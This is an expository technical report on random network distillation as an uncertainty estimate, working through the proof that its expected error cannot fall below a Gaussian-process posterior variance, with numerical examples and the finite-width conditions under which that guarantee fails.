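# When uncertainty from fitting random networks is guaranteed not to fall below the Bayesian posterior variance

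## Measuring uncertainty by copying a random network

Uncertainty estimation attaches to each of a model's predictions a number for how far off that prediction may be. An ordinary neural network does not supply this number. It returns only a prediction, even for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Bayesian statistics offers a solution in principle. One starts with a probability distribution over possible functions (the prior), conditions it on the data to get the posterior, and measures how much the function's value at the input of interest still varies under the posterior. The exact computation is usually intractable for neural networks of useful size, so practitioners rely on substitutes.

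One of the substitutes that need the least computation uses two networks. The first has random weights and is never trained. The second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on the training inputs. The copy tends to be accurate near the training data and inaccurate further away, so its error serves as the uncertainty estimate. Although the random network has nothing to do with the task, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues proved in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (2020) that, on average, this error is never smaller than the posterior variance of a Bayesian model whose prior is the random network. Such an estimate is called conservative because it may overstate the uncertainty but on average does not understate it.

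### Lack of data and noise

A prediction can be uncertain because the model has seen too little data, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or because the outcome itself varies, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. As flips accumulate, a Bayesian's belief about the probability of heads narrows around one half, even though the outcomes stay split between heads and tails. Copying a random network is a way of estimating epistemic uncertainty.

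The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less precise than it looks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty by densities, by information and by variances, as if these were one quantity. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. Young's counterexample has two possible inputs. Every training example is at the first, where the labels are fair coin flips, and the label at the second equals a hidden bit. A million more examples at the first input would give no information about the bit, but one example at the second would reveal it. So "lack of data" has to mean lack of data that is informative about the input in question.

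Variance is the measure used here because it can sensibly be compared with a trained network's squared error. If someone guesses an unknown number and is scored by squared error, their best guess is the mean of their beliefs, and the score they should expect from that guess is the variance of their beliefs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* takes this result from the statistician Philip Dawid. A posterior variance is therefore the smallest squared error that a person holding those beliefs can expect.

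### Gaussian processes and the posterior variance

Calculating the posterior variance exactly requires a suitable prior over functions, and the standard choice is a Gaussian process (GP). Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. For functions, this means that the values at any finite list of inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel fully determine the process. The mean function gives the expected value at each input, and most authors set it to zero for convenience. The kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the two inputs. With this kernel, values at nearby inputs are almost perfectly correlated,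 and values at distant inputs are almost independent.

Now suppose the function's values y at the training inputs X are known exactly, without noise. Write K for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Conditioning the Gaussian on those values gives another Gaussian process, whose mean and variance at a new input x are

posterior mean: k(x, X) K⁻¹ y

posterior variance: k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

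The mean is a weighted sum of the training labels. The variance is the prior variance at x minus a term for the information in the training set, which grows as x becomes more strongly correlated with the training inputs. If the labels have independent noise of variance s², the only change is that K + s²I replaces K, where I is the identity matrix.

Of the two formulas, only the first contains the labels y. Rasmussen and Williams note that this is a property of the Gaussian distribution, whose posterior variance depends on where the observations lie and not on their values. With most other priors, a surprising label can widen the posterior. The Gaussian property is very useful because it means that a method that ignores the task's labels and makes up its own may still recover the posterior variance of a Gaussian process.

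The simplest useful example has one training input and one test input. The prior variance is 1 at each, the correlation between the two function values is 0.8, and there is no noise. (With the kernel above, two inputs about 0.67 apart have this correlation.) The posterior mean at the test input is 0.8 times the label, so a label of 1 gives 0.8 and a label of −2 gives −1.6. The posterior variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for both labels. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes*, from Cambridge University Press, gives the same rule in terms of standard deviations: one observation multiplies the prior standard deviation by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so the factor in this example is 0.6.

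Young's point about the right kind of data also applies to this example. Adding noise of variance 0.5 to the label raises the posterior variance at the test input to about 0.57. Ten such measurements at the same training input reduce it to about 0.39. Even unlimited measurements there can't reduce it below 0.36, because they determine only the value at the training input and leave uncertainty about how the function changes between the two inputs. One exact measurement at the test input would reduce the variance to zero.

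In the limit of infinitely wide layers, a randomly initialised neural network computes a function drawn from a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*). For a network of finite width, this holds only approximately.

### The procedure

The untrained random network is the target network, and the network that learns to copy it is the predictor. The procedure runs as follows.

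1. Draw a target network: pick an architecture with M outputs, fill in its weights at random, and freeze them.
2. Run the target on every training input and record its outputs. These are the labels for the next step. The task's own labels play no part.
3. Train a predictor by gradient descent to reproduce the recorded outputs, with squared error as the loss.
4. At a new input, run both networks, square the difference on each output, and average over the M outputs. The result is the distillation error.
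5. Repeat from the start with a fresh target and a fresh predictor until there are B pairs, and average their distillation errors.

In symbols, with f for a target, g for its predictor, b numbering the pairs and m the outputs, the estimate at x is

(1/BM) Σ_b Σ_m (g_bm(x) − f_bm(x))²

A separate network, trained in the usual way on the real labels, makes the predictions for the task. The pairs do not affect these predictions.

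In the one-point example, suppose a predictor has learned the posterior mean, so at the test input it outputs 0.8 times the training label. If a random target is 1.3 at the training input and 0.5 at the test input, the predictor outputs 1.04, and the squared error is about 0.29. If a second target is −0.5 and 0.4 at those inputs, the predictor outputs −0.4, and the squared error is 0.64. Neither error equals the posterior variance, 0.36. Individual errors vary widely, and only their average over many random targets settles at the posterior variance, or above it if the predictor extrapolates differently, which is why the procedure includes B and M.

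Noise does not enter the labels, because a frozen network gives the same output every time it receives the same input. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a trained network may predict badly:

- it has seen too few similar examples
- the quantity it predicts is random
- the network cannot represent the right function, or lacks information it would need
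- the optimiser has failed to find the best weights

A deterministic target removes the second reason, and a predictor whose architecture can represent the target removes the third. The fourth remains mixed with the first, which is the one of interest. With a deterministic target, however, the distillation error also excludes noise in the task's real labels, so anyone who needs the total uncertainty of a prediction must estimate that noise and add it separately.

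The target is itself a network that the predictor could in principle become, so a powerful enough optimiser might find a predictor that matches the target everywhere, and the error would vanish even at unfamiliar inputs. Burda and colleagues raise this objection and answer it by experiment. They trained predictors on handwritten digits, mixing images of zeros with a varying number of images from one other class, and measured the error on unseen images of that other class. The error was high when the class was rare in training and fell as its share grew. Gradient descent therefore did not match the target everywhere on this problem, though the experiment does not rule out that it could on others. The 2020 proof shows that if a predictor has only the target's outputs on the training inputs, its error, averaged over random targets, cannot fall below the posterior variance, however it is trained.

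### From random priors to a guarantee

The idea of using a frozen random network comes from the 2018 paper by Osband and colleagues, who had a slightly different aim. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and argued that popular uncertainty methods lacked a proper prior. One such method was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and treats the resulting variation as uncertainty. They proved that this variation is the same whether the training set contains each example once or a thousand times, so it cannot shrink as evidence accumulates.

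Osband and colleagues' remedy was an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. They added a fixed random network to each trainable member, and trained the member so that the sum of the two fitted a noisy copy of the data. The sums all agree where there are data, but differ elsewhere because each includes a different random network. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a suitably regularised version of this method produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. For deep networks, Osband and colleagues had only experiments and an analogy to support it.

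Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced later the same year, uses one target and one predictor and rewards an agent for reaching states where the distillation error is high. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards lie hundreds of steps apart, the best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Earlier methods without demonstrations or special access to the game had found about half. Burda and colleagues also noted a link to randomized priors, though they gave no theorem. If every label in the ensemble method is zero, each trainable network must learn to cancel the random network it is paired with, which is the same problem as copying that network with the sign reversed. The distillation error then resembles the variance of an ensemble that is predicting zero.

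Ciosek and colleagues, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, gave guarantees that the uncertainty estimate is conservative, meaning that it does not fall below the Bayesian posterior variance, and that it concentrates, meaning that it converges to zero as the data increase. They also reported better results than deep ensembles on standard vision tasks, both in calibration and in detecting inputs from outside the training distribution.

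### Why it matters which way the estimate errs

An uncertainty estimate that is too low by the same factor everywhere does little harm when an exploring agent uses it to rank states by novelty. The underestimate matters more when a system compares the estimate with a fixed threshold and acts on the result. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, built such a system for video-game characters and a simulated running robot. A learned policy controls the agent until the distillation error at the current state exceeds a threshold. An expert then takes over until the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method in which the error, accumulated over a sliding window of recent observations, helps predict that a robot is about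 to fail.

An uncertainty estimate on the wrong side of the threshold either brings in an expert who was not needed or fails to bring in one who was. In the one-point example, the posterior variance is 0.36, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 should hand over to the expert. But the first of the two targets above gave an error of 0.29, and a system relying on that single pair would have carried on alone. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it applies to the average over targets.

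Carrying on alone is worse when mistakes cannot be undone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes mistakes can be undone, although a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Their agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and they prove that under certain assumptions it does nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The proof uses a distance between states to identify unfamiliar ones. Nobody has a distance that is reliable enough for this on camera images or pages of text, and the distillation error is one candidate to replace it.

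A useful uncertainty estimate must do more than be conservative. An estimate fixed at one million for every input would never understate the uncertainty, but it would make the system ask the expert for help at every step. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, argues that asking for help whenever confidence drops defeats the purpose of autonomy. Concentration rules out such a constant estimate because it requires the distillation error to fall as the training data come to cover the inputs the system meets, and requests for help then fall too.

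## Why the expected error cannot fall below the posterior variance

The predictor has the target's values at the training inputs and must guess the value at a new one. The targets are drawn from a random distribution, so a Bayesian who uses that distribution as the prior has the right beliefs for this problem. The Bayesian's best guess has an average squared error equal to the posterior variance, and no predictor with the same information can do better on average. The formal proof is short, but it depends on a premise about what the predictor knows.

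### Amortized and strict conservativeness

We hold the training inputs X and a test input x fixed, and write f(X) for the list of the target's values at the training inputs. The expected distillation error at x is E[(g(x) − f(x))²], where the average is over random targets f and any randomness in training the predictor g. When the networks have M outputs, the same calculation applies to each, so the proof only needs to consider one.

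Write V(y) for the posterior variance at x after seeing labels y. Ciosek and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. Amortized conservativeness means that

E[(g(x) − f(x))²] ≥ E[V(f(X))]

where the right-hand side averages the posterior variance over the labels that random targets would produce. Strict conservativeness means that

E[(g(x) − f(x))²] ≥ V(y) for every possible list of labels y.

The difference matters because the real task has only one list of labels. Suppose that, under some prior, V(y) is 0.1 for half of the label lists and 0.9 for the other half. An expected error of 0.5 then satisfies the amortized guarantee, but it is far below V(y) if the task's labels are in the half with 0.9. Under a Gaussian-process prior, V(y) is the same for all labels, so the two guarantees are the same.

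### The proof

Lemma 1 of the 2020 paper is the amortized guarantee. Its proof uses m(x), the posterior mean of f(x) given f(X).

1. Take the average in two stages: first over all targets that share the same values f(X), then over those values. During the first stage f(X) is fixed, so the predictor's output g(x) is fixed as well, and only f(x) varies.
2. Insert the posterior mean into the error: g(x) − f(x) = (g(x) − m(x)) + (m(x) − f(x)).
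3. Square both sides. The result is (g(x) − m(x))² + 2(g(x) − m(x))(m(x) − f(x)) + (m(x) − f(x))².
4. Average over f(x) with f(X) still fixed. The term (g(x) − m(x))² does not change, because nothing in it varies. In the cross term, g(x) − m(x) is a constant factor, and m(x) − f(x) averages to zero because m(x) is the mean of f(x). The remaining term, (m(x) − f(x))², averages to V(f(X)) by the definition of variance.
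5. Average over f(X).

This gives

E[(g(x) − f(x))²] = E[V(f(X))] + E[(g(x) − m(x))²]

The last term is the excess term, the expected squared distance between the predictor's output and the posterior mean. It is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and the expected error is therefore at least E[V(f(X))], as the lemma states.

The proof requires that the target's output have finite variance and that f(X) determine g(x). It does not require Gaussian targets, wide networks or gradient descent. For a network of finite width, the prior in the lemma is therefore the distribution of functions that its random weights produce, not the Gaussian process it would approach with infinitely wide layers.

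Proposition 1 adds the assumption that the targets come from a Gaussian process. V(y) is then a single number V, whatever the labels, so its average over random labels equals its value for the task's real labels. The identity becomes

E[(g(x) − f(x))²] = V + E[(g(x) − m(x))²] ≥ V

which is strict conservativeness. Equality holds only if the predictor outputs the posterior mean for every target, apart from a set of targets with probability zero.

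Ciosek and colleagues write that the estimates "never underestimate" the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm. Lemma 1 and Proposition 1 prove this for the expected error, not for an estimate from a handful of targets.

### The one-point example

In the example with one training input and a correlation of 0.8, let t be the target's value at the training input. The value at the test input is then 0.8t + 0.6z, where z is independent of t and has mean zero and variance 1. Consider predictors that multiply the observed value by some number w, so that g(x) = wt. The error is (w − 0.8)t − 0.6z, and its expected square is

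0.36 + (w − 0.8)²

| w | What the predictor does | Excess term | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | outputs the posterior mean | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | repeats the training value | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0 | always outputs zero | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| −1 | repeats the training value with the sign reversed | 3.24 | 3.60 |

Every predictor in the table satisfies the guarantee, even the one that always outputs zero. Its expected error is 1 at both the test input and the training input, although the posterior variance at the training input is zero. This estimate is conservative at both inputs but uninformative, because it is the same at both. The guarantee holds even when a predictor cannot fit the target, though the ability to fit it matters for making the error shrink as data accumulate.

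If the predictor in this example is too small, or the optimiser stops in the wrong place, the output's distance from the posterior mean changes, which affects only the excess term. Such faults can make the estimate needlessly high, but they cannot push its expected value below the posterior variance.

The same holds with many training inputs. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, model a very wide predictor as one that outputs a weighted sum of the target's training values, a f(X), where a is a row of weights. The weights come from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which governs how a very wide network's outputs change under gradient descent. With k for the target's kernel and K for its matrix of values at the training inputs, they obtain the expected error

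k(x, x) − 2a k(X, x) + a K aᵀ

In the one-point example this is 1 − 1.6w + w², which is another way of writing 0.36 + (w − 0.8)². The general formula rearranges in the same way. Let a* = k(x, X) K⁻¹ be the weights that give the posterior mean. Completing the square turns the formula into

V + (a − a*) K (a − a*)ᵀ

The second part, the excess term, cannot be negative because K is a covariance matrix. Jeong and colleagues stress that the error depends on two kernels, the target's and the predictor's. In the rearranged formula, the target's kernel alone sets the lower limit, and a mismatch between the two kernels can only add to the error.

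### What the predictor may know about the target

Step 1 of the proof assumes that f(X) determines g(x), so the predictor can depend on the target only through the target's values at the training inputs. If the predictor has any other source of information about the target, g(x) can vary with f(x) while f(X) stays the same. The cross term in step 4 then need not vanish, and it can be negative.

Real predictors start from random weights, so g(x) is not a function of f(X) alone. The argument still holds as long as the randomness is independent of the target. Let r stand for everything random in the predictor's training, such as its starting weights and the order of the examples. If we fix r as well as f(X) in step 1, g(x) is a fixed number again. Because r is independent of the target, knowing r does not change the posterior distribution of f(x), so the posterior mean and variance stay the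 same and the cross term vanishes for each value of r. Averaging over r at the end leaves the posterior variance unchanged and affects only the excess term.

The effect on the excess term can be large. Jeong and colleagues leave the predictor's starting function out of their formula, but Zanger and colleagues keep it. They show that for very wide networks the final error is a fixed linear combination of the errors before training. In the one-point example,

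final error at x = (starting error at x) − w × (starting error at the training input)

The starting error is the difference between two random functions. If these are independent and have the same kernel, the difference has twice the variance of either one. With w = 0.8, the expected squared error after training is therefore 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. Half of this is the posterior variance, and the other half is excess from the part of the predictor's starting function that training did not remove. Training several predictors on the same target from different starting points, and averaging their outputs before measuring the error, could reduce this excess. With four predictors, the expected error would be 0.36 + 0.36/4 = 0.45.

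Starting from the target's own weights violates the premise. The error is zero at every input before training, so the loss is zero from the first step and the error stays zero, even at unfamiliar inputs. In the one-point example, the estimate would be 0, while the posterior variance is 0.36.

Partial copying has an intermediate effect. Suppose the predictor's starting function has the same kernel as the target and correlation c with it at every input. The starting error then has variance 2(1 − c), and when w = 0.8 the expected final error is 0.72(1 − c). At c = 0.5 this equals the posterior variance, 0.36. At c = 0.9 it is about 0.07, a fifth of the posterior variance. In this example, the estimate stays above the posterior variance when c is below 0.5, but only because the extra error from random initialisation is larger than the reduction caused by the correlation.

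A program can accidentally copy the weights if it resets its random seed before creating each network. If the two architectures are identical, the mistake is easy to detect because the training loss is zero at the first step. It is harder to notice when the predictor has extra layers on top, because only the lower layers match and the loss starts at an ordinary level.

Sharing random layers between the predictor and the target is a problem even if the layers above them are independent. Suppose the target's last hidden layer computes 100 random features and its output is a random weighted sum of them. If the predictor uses the same frozen features, only the 100 weights are unknown, and 100 training inputs are generally enough to solve for them. The predictor then matches the target everywhere. Someone who saw only the target's outputs on the training inputs, and did not know the features,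 would generally still be uncertain about its outputs elsewhere.

All these cases follow one rule. The proof works with any body of information I in place of f(X), and then gives

E[(g(x) − f(x))²] ≥ E[Var(f(x) | I)]

The expected error cannot fall below the target's variance conditional on I, the information used to produce the predictor. If I includes the target's weights, that variance is zero and the guarantee is empty. If an engineer chooses the predictor's size or stopping time by its error on held-out inputs, I also includes the target's values at those inputs. The guarantee then refers to the posterior variance given both the training and held-out inputs, which may be lower than the variance given the training inputs alone. A choice among a few settings conveys little information about the target, so the difference should usually be small, but it is a reason to tune the predictor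 on one set of targets and measure uncertainty with another.

The target can be built from the predictor's starting weights, provided those weights give no information about the target's values. Zanger and colleagues construct such a target by taking the gradient of the predictor's starting output with respect to its weights and multiplying it by a fresh random vector whose entries for the last layer are zero. The vector is independent of the starting weights and has mean zero, so for any given starting weights the target has mean zero at every input and is uncorrelated with the predictor's starting function. At ordinary widths, the starting weights still give some information about the target, because they determine the gradients it combines and therefore its covariance. In the limit of infinite width, the covariance approaches the same fixed kernel for almost every draw of the starting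 weights, so knowing them gives no information about the target's values and the premise holds.

The proof fixes the test input x before drawing the target, so the choice of x cannot depend on the target either. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) uses the distillation error in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and should avoid actions that the recordings do not cover. The method penalises actions with a high error and trains the agent's policy to find actions with a low penalty. This training therefore favours inputs at which this particular target happens to be easy to predict.

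Searching for an action with low error can bring the expected error below the posterior variance. Suppose two test inputs are each about 0.67 from the single training input, in perpendicular directions. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), the function values at the two inputs are independent under the posterior, each with variance 0.36. If the predictor outputs the posterior mean, the squared error on a single output averages 0.36 at each input, but the smaller of the two errors averages only 0.13. Averaging over more outputs or more targets narrows this gap, while searching over thousands of actions widens it. Proposition 1 therefore holds at each action the policy might choose, but not at the one it chooses because the error there is low.

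### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

Burda and colleagues used an experiment on handwritten digits to answer the objection that a predictor might overgeneralise, matching the target even far from the training data. That experiment covered only one dataset. Nikulin and colleagues worked with lists of numbers describing a simulated robot and its action, not images. When they made the predictor larger than the target, it sometimes matched the target on actions outside the recorded data. They therefore gave both networks four layers, whereas Burda and colleagues had added layers to the predictor, as had Ciosek and colleagues.

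The proof's answer does not depend on how gradient descent behaves. A predictor trained only on the target's values at the training inputs can match random targets everywhere only if those values determine the whole function. In that case the posterior variance is also zero, so an error of zero is correct for a Bayesian with that prior.

For example, suppose every target is a straight line whose intercept and slope are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. One exact observation at input 0 reveals the intercept but not the slope. The posterior variance at input 3 is then 9, and no predictor can bring the expected error there below 9. A second exact observation at any other input determines the line, so a predictor that fits a line through the two points matches the target exactly at every input, however far from the data. This predictor has "overgeneralised" in Burda and colleagues'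 sense, but the posterior variance is also zero at every input.

A neural network of finite size is like the line in this respect, but has far more numbers to determine. Methods for recovering a network's weights from its outputs rely on this. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) describes a procedure that queries a teacher network on chosen inputs, trains students on the answers and reconstructs the teacher's neurons from the students. It draws on an earlier result that if a student's outputs match the teacher's on every input, its neurons have the same weights as the teacher's, up to symmetries such as the order of the neurons. A predictor could therefore obtain the target's weights legitimately, by working them out from the outputs at the training inputs. This differs from starting with the weights because the information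 came through f(X). When the outputs determine the network's function, they also reduce the posterior variance to zero.

This reply has a limitation, as the straight-line example shows. If the real task's function is curved, two observations do not determine it, and a reported uncertainty of zero at input 3,000 is badly wrong. The proof compares the error with the posterior variance of a Bayesian who is certain that the function is a line. It does not address whether that belief suits the task.

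In an example with neural networks, Jeong and colleagues trained a standard target and predictor on points on a circle and measured the error across the plane. In the middle of the circle, far from every training point, the errors were low and overlapped with those on the circle. They attribute this to the predictor extrapolating the target accurately. In their wide-network model, the expected error is the posterior variance plus an excess, so if the expected error is low in the middle, the posterior variance under the target's kernel must be low there too. On this account, the random target varied so smoothly that its values on the circle nearly determined its values inside.

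Their remedy changes the target but not how the predictor learns. They replace the random network with cosine waves of random frequency and phase, and a bandwidth setting controls how quickly the waves vary across inputs. In the one-point example, halving the bandwidth of the kernel lowers the correlation between the two inputs from 0.8 to about 0.41. For a Gaussian-process target, this raises the posterior variance at the test input from 0.36 to 0.83, and no choice of w can bring the expected error below 0.83. Extrapolating well no longer helps the predictor much, because the training value carries little information about the test value.

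An exploring agent needs its novelty signal to last, so even a justified fall in the error can be a problem. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the novelty reward in random network distillation disappears over time as the predictor adapts. It calls this a serious drawback and attributes it to unsuitable features in the target. The guarantee does not prevent this, because every state the agent trains on adds to f(X) and can lower the posterior variance at states it has not yet visited, which allows the expected error there to fall too.

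## What the Gaussian-process assumption adds

In Proposition 1, the Gaussian-process assumption serves only to make the posterior variance the same for all labels, which turns the amortized guarantee of Lemma 1 into the strict one.

Under most priors other than Gaussian processes, the posterior variance V(y) depends on the task's labels y. The expected distillation error is the same whatever the labels are, so it is guaranteed not to fall below V(y) only if it is at least the largest value V(y) can take.

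The assumption concerns the target network and not the predictor. The predictor may be narrow, badly trained or not a neural network at all.

A few non-Gaussian targets also have a posterior variance that doesn't depend on the observed values, but this can fail when the training and test inputs are swapped. Suppose the target's value at the training input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its value at the test input is 0.8 times that plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.36. The posterior variance at the test input is then 0.36 for both labels. If we swap the two inputs, an observed value of 0 leaves both signs equally likely, with variance 1, while a large value makes one sign almost certain. With a Gaussian process, the posterior variance doesn't depend on the observed values for any choice of training and test inputs.

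### A target with a random scale

The following counterexample was derived for this report. It uses the one-point example, with its correlation of 0.8, except that each target's variance is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability. The variance is the same at both inputs, and given that variance, the target's values there are jointly Gaussian. The average variance is still 1.

The best predictor still multiplies the training label by 0.8, whichever variance the target has, and its expected error is still 0.36. But a Bayesian also learns about the variance from the label, because a label farther from zero makes the large variance more likely. The posterior variance is 0.36 times the variance the Bayesian expects after seeing the label.

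| Label | Probability that the variance is 1.9 | Posterior variance | Expected distillation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Averaged over labels drawn from this prior, the posterior variance is exactly 0.36, so the amortized guarantee holds. The strict guarantee fails when the label is more than about 0.56 from zero, which is true of 38% of labels drawn from the prior. With a label of 3, the expected error is about half the posterior variance.

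Multiplying the estimate by 1.9 would restore the strict guarantee, but only because no target in this example has a variance above 1.9. If the scale has no upper limit, the posterior variance grows without limit as the label grows, so no finite estimate that does not depend on the labels can always be large enough.

### Why wide random networks are close to Gaussian

A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of its hidden units. When the weights are random and independent, each unit contributes an independent random amount. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many such contributions is approximately Gaussian if their variance is finite. The theorem applies jointly to the outputs at any finite list of inputs, so in the limit the network is a Gaussian process. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks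 to Functional Convergence*, give the covariance of the limit, known as the NNGP kernel:

K(x, x′) = τ² E[φ(z) φ(z′)]

Here φ is the activation function, z and z′ are the values that enter one hidden unit at the inputs x and x′, and each output weight has variance τ²/m in a network with m hidden units. A random bias on the output adds a constant. For rectified linear units (ReLU), which replace negative values with zero, the expectation has a closed form. Without biases, the network's outputs at two inputs of equal length, 40 degrees apart, have a correlation of 0.8, as in the one-point example.

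The formula does not contain the width m, so a target with one hidden layer has exactly the limiting covariance at every width and differs from the limit only in not being Gaussian. In deeper networks, the covariance can also differ from the limit, by an amount of order 1/width, according to *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (Yaida, 2019).

The weights need not be Gaussian. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) proves convergence to a Gaussian process for fully connected networks of any fixed depth, with conditions only on the weights' moments. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds explicit bounds on the distance from the limit. Independence and finite variance are harder to drop. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, study networks whose weights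 are dependent and may be heavy-tailed. As the layers widen, the output approaches a mixture of Gaussians with a random covariance, so the problem in the random-scale example can persist at infinite width.

### How random the scale is at finite width

The output of a finite network with Gaussian output weights also follows a mixture of Gaussians. Once the hidden layers are fixed, the output is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is Gaussian. Its variance depends on the hidden layers, which are random, so the variance is random too.

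By Yaida's formulas, the variance of this scale, relative to the square of its mean, is about five times the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden-layer widths for ReLU networks without biases, and twice that sum for linear networks. Three ReLU layers of 512 units give a standard deviation of about 17% of the mean. In the counterexample, the standard deviation was 90% of the mean, which corresponds to a single ReLU layer of about six units.

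To test the theory, Yaida recorded the outputs of a million random networks for one image of a handwritten digit, with hidden layers of n and 2n units. Narrower networks had less Gaussian outputs. The first-order correction described the outputs well down to an n of about 10 for linear networks and 30 for ReLU networks. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256 and found that their distance from the corresponding Gaussian process fell roughly as a power of the width. This is only indirect evidence about targets, because targets are not trained.

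These experiments look at the outputs for one input at a time. With many training inputs, a small departure from the Gaussian can matter much more, because the scale can be inferred from the labels together. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to calculate this effect. It proves that in a linear network with one hidden layer of N units and one output, the covariance is the NNGP kernel multiplied by a single random number, which has a Gamma distribution with mean 1 and, when the weights have unit variance, variance 2/N.

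Applying Bayes' rule to this distribution gives the posterior variance as a multiple q of the Gaussian-process value. Let a be the number of training examples per hidden unit, and r the average squared size of the labels relative to what the kernel predicts. For a wide layer and noise-free labels, q is approximately the positive solution of

q² − (1 − a)q − ar = 0

provided the inputs have enough dimensions that the labels do not determine the linear function.

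| Examples per hidden unit | q, labels half the predicted size | q, labels twice the predicted size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3.26 |

The random number averages 1, so the best predictor's expected error corresponds to q = 1 in every row. The strict guarantee therefore fails throughout the last column. The failure is negligible with a hundred hidden units per example, but with one unit per example the estimate is half what it should be. Whether a network counts as wide therefore depends on the size of the training set.

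Non-linear networks seem to behave similarly. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) argues that when the number of examples is comparable to the width, the outputs of a network with one hidden layer follow a Student's t-distribution, whose posterior variance also grows with the labels. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) sampled the posteriors of such networks and concluded that finite width mainly rescales the whole kernel. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to deep networks, with at most one data-dependent number per hidden layer. In experiments that included networks with 200 units per layer, its predictions agreed well overall with sampled posteriors at depths up to about ten and with up to about a thousand examples, but discrepancies appeared when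 the depth and the training set were both large.

### Outputs that share hidden layers

A target usually has many outputs that share the same hidden layers. At initialisation these outputs are uncorrelated at any width. In the Gaussian limit that makes them independent, so, as *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains, a Bayesian learns nothing about the others from knowing one output. At finite width the shared random layers make the outputs dependent, so if one is unusually large in magnitude, the others are more likely to be large too. In Yaida's first-order correction, the posterior mean for one output depends on the labels of all the others.

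This affects the proof if the predictor's outputs also share hidden layers. Training then uses the target's values on all M outputs, so the information I that the predictor depends on includes all of them. The lower limit on the expected error becomes the posterior variance given all M outputs, which on average is no larger than the variance given one. A random scale does not lower this limit, because knowing the scale does not change the best guess. The limit can fall if the other outputs reveal how strongly the target's values at different inputs are correlated. Yaida's first-order correction covers only networks with far fewer outputs than hidden units, so we can't use it to determine how large the effect is for a target with hundreds of outputs and hidden layers a few hundred units wide.

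### A finite number of weights

The third effect of finite width appears only with a lot of data. A target with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and 64 outputs has 108,736 weights and biases. About 1,700 training images, with 64 recorded outputs each, give as many numbers. Matching the count does not prove that these outputs determine the network. If they do, the target's own posterior variance is zero everywhere, while the limiting Gaussian process generally stays uncertain at new inputs. Gradient descent may still fail to find the weights.

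Bounds on the distance between the two distributions do not rule this out. Wiederhold and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the outputs of one distribution to match the other. For n inputs and m hidden units, they derive a bound proportional to √(n/m) under a condition that they verify for polynomial activations, so the bound is of little use unless the width exceeds the number of inputs. The problem can remain even when the distance is tiny. Suppose we take a Gaussian target and replace the digits of its training value from the fifth decimal place onwards with the digits of its test value. This changes the training value by at most 0.0001, yet anyone who can read those digits knows the test value exactly. Noise in the recorded outputs would hide the digits, but the outputs of a frozen network have no noise.

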